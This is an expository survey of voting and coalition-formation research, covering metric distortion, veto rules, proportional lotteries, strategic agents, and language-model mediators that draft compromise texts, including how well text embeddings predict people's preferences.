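A voting rule that uses only rankings may miss the best proposal, even if it is designed to maximise total benefit. *Metric distortion* measures how much worse than the best proposal its choice can be. Agents and proposals are represented as points in a space, and each agent ranks the proposals from nearest to farthest. The rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio, over all rankings and all distances that fit them, between the agents' total distance to the proposal it picks and their smallest total distance to any proposal.

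*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two agents who disagree about two proposals, a and b. If the rule picks a, the agent who prefers b might be exactly at b, with the other agent halfway between the proposals, at distance 1 from each. The total distance is then 3 for a and 1 for b. The same can happen in reverse if the rule picks b, so no rule that avoids chance can have a distortion below 3. Tossing a coin gives an average total distance of 2 in this example.

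Several rules guarantee a distortion of 3. Cai and colleagues have lowered the best guarantee for rules that use chance to 2.1248, and no such rule can get below 2.1126. They credit the main ideas of their analysis to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026) points out that most of these lotteries can give some chance to a proposal that most agents find unacceptable. Its lottery has only two possible winners and still guarantees a distortion below 3.

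A distortion of 3 may guarantee very little improvement over the status quo. For the agents at 1, 10 and 10, the total distance is 9 at the best proposal and 21 at the status quo. The ratio is 2.33, so the group could keep the status quo and still be within a factor of 3 of the best proposal's total.

### Bargaining in random pairs

Agents can do better if they reveal how strongly they feel, and bargaining is one way to get them to do so. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain, Goel and colleagues, 2017) proposes a process that starts from some agent's ideal point. In each round, two randomly chosen agents bargain, and the current outcome stands if they fail to agree. Whatever they agree on becomes the fallback for the next pair.

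The strongest results are for *median graphs*, which include lines, trees, grids and texts made of yes-or-no clauses. For any three points in a median graph, exactly one point, called the median, lies on a shortest path between each pair. The median is the middle point on a line, and for three texts it is the text made up of every clause that appears in at least two of them. Fain and colleagues show that two agents who follow Nash's bargaining rule always settle on the median of their ideal points and the current outcome.

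In the long run, the expected total distance is at most 1.208 times the smallest possible. The ratio falls below 1.22 within nine rounds, which involve at most 20 agents however large the population is. In these spaces, a rule that always picks some agent's ideal point can't guarantee a ratio below 2, and a single round of bargaining can't guarantee one below 1.316.

When two bargainers are drawn with replacement from agents at 1, 10 and 10, both want 10 with probability 4/9 and both want 1 with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the median is the current outcome. The outcome is therefore at 10 for four fifths of the time and at 1 for the rest. The expected total distance is 10.8, which is 1.2 times the minimum of 9. The worst split between two such factions is about 29% to 71%, with a ratio of 1.207, so the bound is almost exact.

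Bargaining also helps the five agents who got stuck with three clauses. Each clause has either three supporters or two, and the side with three wins about 69% of the time. The expected total distance is about 15% above the minimum, and no three coalitions ever have to coordinate.

In Euclidean space, compromises between two coalitions always find the most-supported proposal, whereas Fain and colleagues guarantee only a factor of 3 for spaces that are not median graphs. They also show that their process rarely produces terrible outcomes in any space, since even the average of the squared total distance stays within a constant factor of the best. Picking a random agent's favourite has no such guarantee.

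### Groups of two, three or four

Pairs who can agree on any outcome have to think of one themselves, so other models give small groups a list of proposals. The result depends on how the groups use the list. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (Goel, Goyal and Munagala, 2025) describes a population in which everyone is at a distance of just over 1 from one shared proposal. Every possible group of k people also has its own proposal, at distance 1 from its members and 3 from everyone else. If each group names its favourite, it names its own proposal, and the distortion remains 3 for any fixed group size.

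Goel and colleagues avoid this by having each group compare only two proposals at a time. The group backs the one with the smaller total distance to its members, assuming that a member who cares a lot will persuade one who is nearly indifferent. The winner is the proposal that beats the most others. With groups of three, the distortion is at most 2.78, which is better than any rule without chance or discussion can guarantee. In another version, the group's choice is random, and members with stronger preferences have more influence on it. Groups of four then reach 1.91, below the limit for lotteries without discussion. In both versions, the distortion approaches 1 as the groups grow, and the group size needed to reach a given distortion doesn't depend on the number of proposals.

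Pairs do much worse in the first version, with a distortion of 4.41. Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *Deliberation via Matching*, reduce this to 3 by matching each agent with one who disagrees about the two proposals being compared, and counting the results of these conversations along with the individual votes. In the example with a and b, the agent at b would persuade the one in the middle. With only two proposals, the method has a distortion of 2, the lowest that votes and paired conversations can guarantee without randomness.

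Munagala and colleagues' rule uses only the results of contests between two proposals. Without discussion, the best distortion for such rules is between 3.11 and 3.93. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) narrows this gap. With sampling, hardly anyone in a large population would have to compare more than one pair of proposals or have more than one conversation.

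All of these guarantees assume that discussion reveals how strongly people feel. When Goel and colleagues make the outcome depend less on the strength of preferences, the distortion gets worse and no longer approaches 1. Even a distortion of 1 would not help the agent at position 1, because the total distance is smallest at position 10.

### Vetoes and total distance

Some rules that achieve a distortion of 3 are veto rules, although vetoes are usually a way to protect minorities. In *plurality veto*, each proposal starts with one point for every agent who ranks it first. Each agent in turn then removes one point from her least favourite of the proposals that still have points. The last proposal to lose its points wins.

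The proof of the bound is short. Let w be the winner and o the proposal with the smallest total distance. When an agent v removes a point from a proposal c, that point came from some agent v′ whose favourite is c. At that moment w still has points, so v is at least as close to w as to c. The distance from v to c is at most the length of the detour from v to o, on to v′, and from there to c. The last leg is no longer than the distance from v′ to o, because c is the favourite of v′. So

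d(v, w) ≤ d(v, o) + 2 d(v′, o).

Each agent removes one point and supplies one, so summing over all agents shows that w's total distance is at most three times o's.

The order in which agents take turns can affect which proposal wins. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) avoids this by having all agents remove points at the same time and speed, which treats them alike and keeps the distortion at 3. It also generalises the proportional veto core, which counts every proposal equally, by giving proposals different weights. If each proposal is weighted by its number of first places, a group needs more agents to block a proposal with many first places, and every proposal in the core has a distortion of at most 3. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) finds that plurality veto and Moulin's older method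 of voting by veto are versions of the same rule.

The weights matter a great deal for minorities. When 51 agents rank three proposals a, b, c and 49 rank them c, b, a, plurality veto selects a. The compromise, b, starts with no points and cannot win. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-ApprovalVeto*, study a family of rules that range from plurality veto to the proportional veto core. Each agent gives a point to each of her top k proposals and later removes k points, starting from the bottom of her ranking. With k = 1, this is plurality veto, apart from how it handles ties. If k is the number of proposals, every proposal starts with the same score, and the winners are exactly the proportional veto core. In the example above, k = 3 gives every proposal 100 points. The majority has enough vetoes to eliminate c and the minority has enough to eliminate a, so b wins.

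A larger k gives better protection and a worse guarantee for the total. This is how it looks with ten proposals:

| k | A proposal cannot win if this share ranks it last | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than a half | 3 |
| 3 | more than a third | 7 |
| 5 | more than a fifth | 11 |
| 10 | more than a tenth | 19 |

The actual loss in total benefit can be tiny. If the 51 agents are at 0, the 49 are at 10 and b is at 5, the total distance is 490 for a and 500 for b. Choosing b adds 2% to the total distance and halves the distance for the worst-off agents.

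As an example of a large loss in total benefit, suppose two of three agents are exactly at proposal z, at distance 2 from both x and y. One of them ranks x last and the other ranks y last. The third agent is at distance 1 from all three proposals and ranks z last by a tiny margin. With k = 3, each agent uses all her vetoes on a different proposal, and all three proposals tie. If the group picks x, the total distance is 5, compared with 1 for z. The third agent's vetoes cancel out the other two agents' strong preference for z, even though she hardly cares which proposal wins, because rankings don't show how strongly each agent cares.

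The conflict disappears if the group judges an outcome by its distance from the farthest agent. For every k, this distance is at most three times the smallest that any proposal could achieve, and Kizilkaya and Kempe show that no deterministic rule can guarantee less. So plurality veto is as good as the full veto core by this measure, even though it protects minorities much less from their last choices. They leave this mismatch between the two measures of protection as an open question.

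### Sharing power by lottery

A minority with a veto may avoid its worst outcome but still never get its favourite. In *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) measure a group's power by the probability of winning it can guarantee for an option of its choice. Under majority rule, 51% of the agents have all the power and the other 49% have none. Drawing one ballot at random and adopting its first choice gives every group power in proportion to its size, but gives nobody a reason to name a compromise instead of their favourite.

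Heitzig and colleagues propose methods meant to combine proportional power with compromise. Suppose three factions with 55%, 25% and 20% of the agents each have a favourite that the others dislike. Each favourite then wins with a probability equal to its faction's share. If the two larger factions like another option almost as much as their favourites, that option wins with probability 80%, and the smallest faction's favourite keeps its 20%. If all three factions like an option almost as much as their favourites, that option is certain to win.

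One of the two methods, the *Nash Lottery*, uses agents' ratings to assign each option a probability, maximising the product of the agents' expected ratings. In the other, *MaxParC*, ratings are conditional promises. An agent who rates an option 30 approves it if fewer than 30% of the agents do not approve it. Once all approvals are determined, the method draws a ballot at random and, from the options approved on it, adopts the one with the most approvals overall.

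The housing cooperative shows why the promises need conditions. If Ana and Ben approve the mixed draft (3, 3, 3) unconditionally, Chloe can withhold her approval. Her own draft then wins a third of the time and the mixed draft otherwise, so her average distance from her ideal point is 4.9, compared with 7.3 if the mixed draft always wins. She therefore has no reason to cooperate, and neither do the others. If each of them instead rates the mixed draft at 30 and Chloe withdraws, a third of the group does not approve it, so Ana and Ben's approvals lapse too. All three drafts then have an equal chance, and Chloe's average distance is 8.5. She does better to support the compromise, which then wins with certainty.

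Under these methods, the status quo is no longer the fallback, so a small faction can block less, but agents can end up worse off than under the status quo. With a random ballot, the agents at 1, 10 and 10 have an expected total benefit of 9, compared with 4 under full support and a maximum of 12. The agent at 1 loses 5 on average. Proposal 7 would give each agent, with certainty, the same benefit or loss they would get on average from the ballot, so if they dislike risk at all, they have a reason to agree on it.

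*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports simulations of more than 2.5 million group decisions. Average satisfaction, measured from 0% for an agent's least favourite option to 100% for her favourite, was around 67% under four common majority methods, 61% under both new methods and 57% under a random ballot. Under MaxParC, the most likely option won with a probability of about 65% on average, so chance still played a considerable part. Heitzig and Simmons also compared MaxParC with range voting, which picks the option with the highest total rating. In more than three quarters of the cases, the gap in benefit between the average and the worst-off agent under range voting was at least seven times the loss in average benefit from switching to MaxParC.

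Heitzig and colleagues recommend lotteries for frequent decisions with low stakes, where good and bad luck can even out. They also ran an experiment in which people chose either MaxParC or plurality voting to divide up money. A sizable fraction preferred MaxParC, but participants in the majority strongly preferred majority voting.

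## What changes when agents are strategic, far-sighted or uncertain?

In *United for Change*, agents truthfully report which proposals they prefer to the status quo, even when refusing some of them would get them more. In the earlier example, the agents are at 1, 10 and 10 on a line, with the status quo at 0. If all three are truthful, every proposal between 0 and 2 has three supporters, and the process ends around one of them. If the two agents at 10 instead refuse everything except 10, that proposal has two supporters and no other has more than one, so 10 becomes the most supported. Each of the two gains 10 instead of less than 2. The agent at 1 can't retaliate, because she can only withdraw support from proposals the other two have already refused.

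This works only if both agents refuse everything except 10. If only one of them does, then both 10 and every proposal below 2 have two supporters, and the outcome depends on which pair forms first. The two agents must also be able to win without the third. If change required unanimity, their refusal would preserve the status quo unless the agent at 1 gave in, and the three would have to bargain again.

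Agents benefit from lying here because they care how far the outcome is from their ideal points. If an agent cared only whether the group adopted something she approves, she would have no reason to lie in a simple count of approvals. Refusing a proposal she approves could only help another proposal win, and that one would be no better for her.

### What false reports do to the guarantees

The process still ends when agents lie about what they approve, because the proofs that it ends use only the sizes of coalitions. A group of n agents can still make at most 2ⁿ compromises between two coalitions.

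The guarantee of success is less robust. On a line, follow moves always lead truthful agents to a most-supported proposal, but they may not if, for example, five agents with ideal points between 4 and 8 each pretend to accept only one or two proposals.

| Agent | Claims to approve | Current coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | alone, around 4 |
| 2 | 6 | with agent 3, around 6 |
| 3 | 4 and 6 | with agent 2, around 6 |
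| 4 | 8 | with agent 5, around 8 |
| 5 | 4 and 8 | with agent 4, around 8 |

The claims follow the same pattern as the true preferences of the five agents who got stuck with three clauses. Three agents claim to approve 4, but they belong to three different coalitions, and no two coalitions can form a larger one. If all five were truthful, they could unite around 3.

A platform could prevent such claims by asking agents for their ideal points and computing their approvals itself. On a line, any ideal point that implies approving 10 also implies approving every smaller step in that direction, so the two agents at 10 could no longer refuse the small changes.

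Agents could still lie in other ways. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon assume that their mediator knows all ideal points, perhaps because agents disclose them. The mediator places a compromise at the weighted average of two coalitions' proposals. If two agents at 4 and 10 each form a coalition of one and propose their ideal points, it suggests 7. If the second agent claims to want 11.8, it suggests 7.9, which is 0.9 closer to what she really wants and which the first agent still barely prefers to the status quo. If she claimed to want 12 or more, the first agent would refuse, so she needs to know roughly where the first agent stands.

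### When one agent controls the agenda

A proposer can also exploit truthful voters without lying. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies a *setter*, the only agent who can make a proposal. The others can only accept the proposal or reject it and keep the status quo.

Suppose five agents want 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10, the status quo is 0, and a proposal needs three votes. The agent at 3 is decisive, because the two agents above her approve every positive proposal she approves. She accepts anything between 0 and 6, so a setter who wants 10 proposes 5.9 and wins with three votes. The decisive agent gains 0.1 and the setter gains 5.9.

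The setter's power depends on how bad the status quo is for the decisive agent. If the status quo were −2, she would accept anything below 8, and if it were −4, anything below 10. If it were 3, she would reject any change. A setter may therefore benefit from a status quo that nearly everyone dislikes.

The coalition-formation process limits this power by letting everyone make proposals. All five agents approve 1.9, so the three who support 5.9 can still form a larger coalition with the other two, and the process can't end until all five are in one coalition. But in the version that stops as soon as a coalition has a majority, whoever first gathers three agents around 5.9 wins.

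The decisive agent accepts 5.9 because she considers only this one vote. If she expected even a 10% chance that somebody would propose 3 after a rejection, she would gain 0.3 on average by waiting, three times what she gains by accepting.

### Judging a move by where it leads

Konishi and Ray (2003), in *Coalition formation as a dynamic process*, model players who take such consequences into account. In every period, the players receive payoffs that depend on the current *state*, which includes the coalitions that exist. Agreements bind their members for only one period. A player's *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, measures her patience, so that a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ to her now. If the process moves from state x to state y with probability p(x, y), the value of x to player i is

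vᵢ(x) = uᵢ(x) + δᵢ Σ p(x, y) vᵢ(y),

where uᵢ(x) is her payoff in the current period and the sum covers all states y, including x itself.

The process is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. First, a group changes the state only if no member's value falls and no other move available to the group would be better for all its members. Second, the state changes whenever some group has a move that raises the value for every member. Moves and values determine each other, so it is not obvious that an equilibrium exists. Konishi and Ray prove that one always does when the number of states is finite, though players may have to move at random. According to *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium* (Vartiainen, 2011), there is always an equilibrium that involves no chance and eventually settles down, provided that moves may depend on what happened earlier.

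One of Konishi and Ray's examples has three players with the following payoffs.

| Coalitions | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three together | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 together, 1 alone | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| any other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all three start together, short-sighted players 1 and 2 leave player 3, because each then gets 3 instead of 2. Player 2 then leaves player 1 for player 3, and player 1 gets nothing. A patient player 1 foresees this and would rather stay with the others. But player 2 can also leave alone, get nothing for one period and then join player 3. This gives her 4 instead of 2 in every later period, which is worth the wait if her discount factor is above ½.

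So far-sighted players end up with a coalition of two and a total payoff of 5, although all three would have received 6 by staying together. The agents in *United for Change* would not have split up, because they never leave a coalition for a smaller one.

The pair of players 2 and 3 is stable in the sense that economists call the *core*, which means that no group could leave and make all its members better off. Konishi and Ray prove that if patient players follow a deterministic equilibrium that always leads to the same final state, that state is in the core. Nearly every core state can also be the final state of such an equilibrium.

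Equilibria with several possible final states can end outside the core. In another example, four players together get 4, 3, 2 and 2. Players 2, 3 and 4 would each get more by leaving together, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 4. But player 3 would then leave them to get 4 with player 1, and player 2 would be left with player 4 and get only 2. A patient player 2 therefore refuses to leave, and all four stay together.

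The results about the core assume that a coalition's payoffs don't depend on what other coalitions do. This assumption fails when a group chooses one rule for everybody, since the agent at 1 loses 8 when the other two adopt 10. Konishi and Ray's general model allows for such effects, and their existence proof applies to texts made of yes-or-no clauses. They leave open whether the proof extends to a continuum of states, such as points in Euclidean space.

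Foresight can also help a group. Konishi and Ray show that if all players always receive the same payoff, patient players reach the best outcome. This suggests that three far-sighted agents who all want 10 would not settle for 0.1, although they might in the original process.

It would also help the five agents who got stuck with three clauses. Agent 3 is in a coalition of two around clause 2, but would also accept clause 1, which agent 1 supports alone. If she joined agent 1, she would still be in a coalition of two, and the text would be just as far from her ideal. Agent 5 could then join them, and the most-supported text would have the backing of all three agents who approve it. The rules forbid agent 3's move because agent 1's coalition is smaller than hers, but without this rule the process might never end.

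### Coalitions that pay their members

Short-sighted players can sometimes escape a bad arrangement by experimenting. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and the Core* (Dieckmann and Schwalbe, 1998; journal version Arnold and Schwalbe, 2002) describes players who earn money together and have to divide it. From time to time, a player can choose a coalition and demand a share of its earnings, and she makes the choice that would pay her most if nobody else changed anything. If a coalition can't meet its members' demands, each member gets only what she could earn alone.

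In one example, a player alone earns 2, two together earn 5 and all three earn 8. The three have split the 8 so that player 1 gets 4 and players 2 and 3 get 2 each. Players 2 and 3 could earn 5 as a pair instead of their combined 4, but neither gains by leaving alone, so they stay. Like the ten agents on the line, they are stuck because they can only move one at a time.

Dieckmann and Schwalbe therefore let players experiment. Whenever a group could do better together, each member occasionally makes a choice that doesn't benefit her immediately. For instance, player 2 might go off alone, which gives player 3 a reason to join her. The process then stops only at divisions in the core, and it reaches one with probability 1 if the core isn't empty. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes.

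However, the core can be empty. If any two of three players can earn 10, and all three together also earn only 10, some pair always gets less than the 10 it could earn by itself. In Dieckmann and Schwalbe's example, one player takes everything, her partner leaves to join the third player and demands all 10, and the same thing happens in the new coalition. A most-supported proposal, by contrast, always exists when there are finitely many agents who each approve something. That makes it easier to guarantee that a process finds one, but it doesn't protect the proposal from agents who prefer something else.

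### Learning about partners

The players in these models know what each coalition can achieve. In *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010) study agents who have to learn this, continuing work from their 2008 conference paper, *Sequential Decision Making in Repeated Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*. Their example is a group of plumbers, electricians and carpenters who form teams, build houses, divide the revenue and regroup. Each knows her own skill but not the others'. If a house sells for a high price, a plumber who worked on it concludes that her partners are probably skilled.

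For example, an agent may think an electrician is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. Skilled electricians get a high price 80% of the time and unskilled ones 30% of the time. After seeing the electrician get one high price, the agent should raise the probability that the electrician is skilled from 50% to about 73%.

She also has to decide how much to experiment. Suppose a familiar partner earns her 60 per house, while a new one would earn her either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. For a single house, she should choose the familiar partner, since the new one would earn her only 50 on average. If she has ten houses to build and can learn the new partner's skill from one, she should try him. If he is good, she earns 1,000, and if not, she returns to the familiar partner and earns 540 from the other nine houses. The average is 770, compared with 600 if she never tries him.

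Calculating the best policy exactly is infeasible in larger cases, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier developed several approximations. In their experiments, one performed consistently well in various settings. Agents could also use what they had learned about a partner in one kind of task when they met that partner in another. They benefited from learning even when their coalitions never became stable.

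The learning model leaves out strategic bargaining, which *Coalitional Bargaining with Agent Type Uncertainty* treats separately as a game between agents who don't know one another's abilities. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier consider it practically infeasible to compute an equilibrium of a game with both learning and bargaining. In earlier work with others, they extended Dieckmann and Schwalbe's process to uncertain abilities. The extended process still reaches an outcome that is stable given the agents' beliefs about each other, if one exists.

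Agents are uncertain where others' ideal points lie, and votes provide evidence. On a line with the status quo at 0, if an agent votes truthfully, approves 6 and rejects 10, her ideal point is above 3 and no higher than 5. Voting on a proposal that will probably fail may therefore be worthwhile, because the votes help the mediator write a better one. But agents who know that the mediator learns from their votes have another reason to misreport.

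### How much does a manipulator need to know?

*United for Change* leaves strategic agents to future work, and in December 2025 Briman, Shapiro and Talmon still listed agents who misreport preferences or anticipate coalitions as an open direction. They also left open how to design mediators that plan several mergers ahead. They further suggest letting agents compare a proposal with their coalition's current one instead of the status quo. By itself, this would stop the process before it began, because agents who start at their ideal points can't get any closer to them. Agents would also have to value larger coalitions, and the outcome would depend on how much distance they would accept for each additional ally.

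The simple model is easiest to defend for large online groups. *United for Change* assumes so many possible proposals that agents can't list the ones they approve, and agents who know this little may be unable to tell which lies would help them, since that depends on what the others want. Suppose the status quo is 0 and, of 100 agents, 45 want 1, 45 want −5 and 10 want 10. If everyone is truthful, proposals between 0 and 2 have 55 supporters. If the ten refuse everything except 10, no proposal has a majority and the status quo stays, so they miss an outcome up to 2 closer to what they want. If instead 60 agents wanted 10 and 40 wanted 1, the 60 could secure 10 by the same refusal.

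This defence is weaker if the platform shows how many people support each proposal. Agents need this information to choose the larger coalition, but with it the ten agents could refuse smaller changes at first, watch how much support 10 attracts, and give in only when 10 is clearly failing.

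## Can a language model write the compromise proposals?

The process of Elkind and colleagues depends on someone thinking of new proposals. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon use a program, the mediator, to do this. It picks two of the current coalitions and suggests a proposal they could unite around. The members vote, and a rule determines who moves. The proposals can be points in the plane or short texts, and a language model writes the texts.

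### How the mediator picks coalitions and proposals

Each agent starts as its own coalition. The mediator calculates the centre of all the coalitions' proposals, giving larger coalitions more weight. It then draws one coalition at random, with a probability proportional to e^(αd), where d is the coalition's distance from the centre as a fraction of the largest distance. For example, if three coalitions have d = 0, 0.5 and 1, and α is 1, their probabilities are about 19%, 31% and 51%, so the mediator favours distant coalitions. If α is −1, it favours central ones to the same degree, and if α is 0, all three are equally likely. Whatever α is, the mediator pairs the drawn coalition with the one closest to it.

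Briman, Shapiro and Talmon define the compromise as the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the two coalitions' proposals, and mistakenly equate this with the weighted average. Suppose three agents support 0 on a line and two support 10. For a point x in between, the weighted sum is 0.6x + 0.4(10 − x) = 4 + 0.2x, which is smallest at 0, the larger coalition's own proposal. The weighted average, 4, is the point with the smallest weighted sum of *squared* distances. Under the literal definition, the mediator would suggest something new only to coalitions of equal size, and every point between their proposals would then be equally good. In the version for texts, the mediator uses the average.

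Averaging may take several attempts. Among the ten agents on the line, four support 5, and three support 1 and approve only proposals between 0 and 2. The average across these seven agents is about 3.3, which only the four accept. Once the four adopt it, the next average is 2.3, which again only they accept. After they adopt that, the third average is 1.7, which all seven accept. The rules of *United for Change* would forbid the first two steps, because neither puts any agent in a larger coalition. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon drop that condition and even let agents move to a smaller coalition, so the proofs that the process must end no longer apply.

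Repeated averaging can also fail. In the earlier example with five agents in the plane, neither the first average nor any later one wins new supporters, because they all lie on the vertical axis, where no point has approvers in both coalitions. If the group needed four supporters, the mediator could keep suggesting points closer and closer to the status quo forever.

### Who moves, and when the process stops

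In the simplest version, agents vote for exactly the proposals they approve. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon also let agents sometimes accept a proposal that is worse for them than the status quo. If the proposal is at distance d from an agent's ideal point, she accepts it with probability

2/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−d²/(2σ²)).

The parameter σ is supposed to measure how altruistic an agent is. But the formula uses the height of a bell curve as the probability, and the curve's peak gets lower as σ increases. In the simulations in the plane, the probability is at most 8% when σ is 10 and at most 2.7% when σ is 30. If σ were below about 0.8, the probability could exceed 100%.

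After the vote, if a coalition has no *coalition discipline*, every member who voted yes moves to the new coalition. With discipline, those members move only if a minimum number of their coalition's members voted yes. The other members stay in either case. In the simulations, the process stopped once a coalition contained half of all agents.

In their simulations in the plane, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon placed 10 to 1,000 agents in a square 200 units wide, either evenly or in up to four clusters, and ran each setting 100 times. A run failed if it needed more than 10,000 suggestions. When agents followed coalition discipline and voted without randomness, some runs always failed. All other combinations succeeded. This is probably because the mediator always makes the same suggestion to the same two coalitions, so disciplined agents who refuse it once will refuse it every time unless votes are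 partly random. Without discipline, a few agents can move on their own, which changes the coalitions and therefore the next suggestion.

The number of suggestions grew in proportion to the number of agents. Discipline brought the winning proposal about 10 units closer to its supporters on average, while favouring distant coalitions moved it slightly further away. The paper also reports that larger groups had shorter distances, but in the regression in Briman, Shapiro and Talmon's longer workshop version, the distance increases with the number of agents.

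### From points to sentences

To apply the mediator to texts, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon use an *embedding*, which turns each text into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should end up close together. A simulation runs as follows.

1. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, writes a sentence of at most 15 words for each agent on how to deal with global warming. This sentence is the agent's ideal point.
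2. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 512 numbers.
3. The mediator picks two coalitions and calculates the average of their sentences' vectors, weighted by coalition size.
4. GPT-3.5 writes ten sentences that combine the two coalitions' sentences, again with at most 15 words each.
5. The mediator suggests the sentence whose vector is closest to the average.
6. The program computes the agents' votes by comparing distances between vectors, as in the plane.

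The distance between two texts is √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between their vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 at 60 degrees and 2 for opposite vectors. The guarantee for Euclidean space doesn't carry over, because it requires that the group can make arbitrarily small changes to the status quo. The average vector usually doesn't correspond to any sentence, and the mediator can only choose the best of ten.

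Briman, Shapiro and Talmon simulated groups of 10 to 1,000 agents, with and without discipline and with several values of α and σ, running each combination 50 times. They compared five mediators. The first three choose from ten blends and differ only in the wording of their request to GPT-3.5.

| Mediator | Average number of suggestions |
|---|---|
| ten blends, first wording | 4.8 |
| ten blends, second wording | 5.1 |
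| ten blends, third wording | 5.5 |
| a single blend | 7.5 |
| a random sentence | 41.8 |

The averages for the first three mediators must come almost entirely from groups of ten. Each suggestion unites at most two coalitions, so ten agents who start alone need at least four suggestions to form a coalition of five, and 20 agents need at least nine to form a coalition of ten. The best mediator came close to the minimum of four, so a stronger language model could hardly do better, and GPT-4o mini gave the same pattern.

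For larger groups, the regression in the workshop version gives about one suggestion per agent, or roughly 1,000 for 1,000 agents. If a coalition grew by one member at a time, its first members would have to vote almost 500 times before it included half the group.

A low number of suggestions doesn't necessarily mean good compromises. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon show one run in which ten agents want different ways to fight for minority rights. After five merges, four agents support "Support advocacy and minority rights". The mediator then combines them with an agent whose ideal is voting for candidates who prioritise minority rights, and writes "Participate in protests to show solidarity". Only one of the five had originally wanted people to join protests. The others had wanted voting, support for organisations, support for minority-owned businesses, and conversations with friends and family,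 none of which the sentence mentions. The process stops because the coalition includes half the agents, which is not quite a majority.

The agents in this run didn't really disagree, since a person could do all five things. The same is largely true of the simulations on global warming. GPT-3.5 wrote suggestions for dealing with it, so presumably no agent opposed dealing with it.

### Does a short distance mean agreement?

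The simulations computed votes from the encoder's distances, without asking any people. The mediator used the same distances to choose among the blends, so it is unsurprising that choosing the closest of ten blends won votes faster than taking the first one. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon explicitly assume that agents prefer texts closer to their own, and acknowledge that this may not hold in every domain. The *Coalition Formation Demo*, a website that Hillel Ohayon built for a university course, advertises a guarantee that every member of the winning coalition "genuinely" prefers the result to the status quo, but the algorithm guarantees only that the result is closer in the embedding.

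Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested whether closeness between text embeddings predicts what people prefer. They collected 11 datasets with 1,462 participants from surveys and the online platforms Polis and Remesh. Each test compares a participant's own text with two statements that the participant rated differently. The embedding is right if the preferred statement is closer to that text, which would happen half the time by chance.

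The four main encoders that Blair and colleagues tested were right 58% to 65% of the time, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large 63%. The encoders thus contain some information about preferences, but this may come mostly from wording, because people who share an opinion often use similar words. To separate opinion from wording, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write two versions of participants' texts, one with the same opinion in different words and one with the opposite opinion in mostly the same words. In one example, the original says that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics, and the reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". One encoder gave the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original, compared with 0.82 for the version with the same opinion.

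| Encoder | Right on real ratings | Right when wording and opinion conflict |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| sentence-T5-XL, retrained on rewritten texts | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| sentence-T5-XL, adjusted with votes on the topic | 77.6% | 81.1% |

These encoders are all newer than the one in the coalition simulations. The simulated agents make the same comparison, each voting on the basis of whether the proposal or the status quo is closer to its own sentence. Suppose computed votes are right 65% of the time, whether they are yes or no. In a group of 100 with a computed coalition of 51, only about 33 members would really approve the proposal. About 17 of the 49 outsiders would also approve it, so half the group might still support it, but the program couldn't identify the supporters.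 The real error rate could be higher, because the mediator picks the blend with the best distance, and a blend may score well simply by repeating the coalitions' words.

The last two rows of the table show two ways to improve the distances. Blair and colleagues treat similarity as the sum of two parts, one for opinions and one for everything else, such as topic and style. Standard encoders give both parts the same weight. For the first method, they retrained the encoder on invented examples in which similar wording points to the wrong answer. They prove that giving less weight to the non-opinion part always improves the predictions on such examples. This method requires no votes from the group.

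The second method uses votes to find the directions in the embedding that matter for a given topic, and keeps only those. It needs about 50 comparisons to outperform the retrained encoder, and its accuracy stops improving at about 20 dimensions. In this smaller space, the model predicts preferences from straight-line distance to an ideal point, as Elkind and colleagues do. When Blair and colleagues replaced distance with a simpler measure that uses only inner products, accuracy barely changed on real ratings, but on cases where wording and opinion conflicted, it fell from 81.1% to 73.3%. This is some evidence for modelling opinions as points in Euclidean space, although the space has far more dimensions than the four or so in which an exact search for the most-supported proposal is practical.

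Even with votes, the distances give the wrong answer more than a fifth of the time, and Blair and colleagues advise against basing binding decisions on them. The researchers also tested only how each person ranks statements, not whether a given distance means the same for different people. Approval depends only on the ranking, but a mediator that averages positions, or a group that wants to maximise total benefit, also needs distances that are comparable between people.

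Another approach is to let people vote and use the embedding only to arrange the statements. Grossi and Talmon, two of the researchers behind the original coalition model, took part in such a project. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) places statements on a line and looks for the stretch with the most agreement. Each statement's score is the number of people who approve it minus the number who don't. The method selects the stretch with the highest total score, so topics that come up often count for more.

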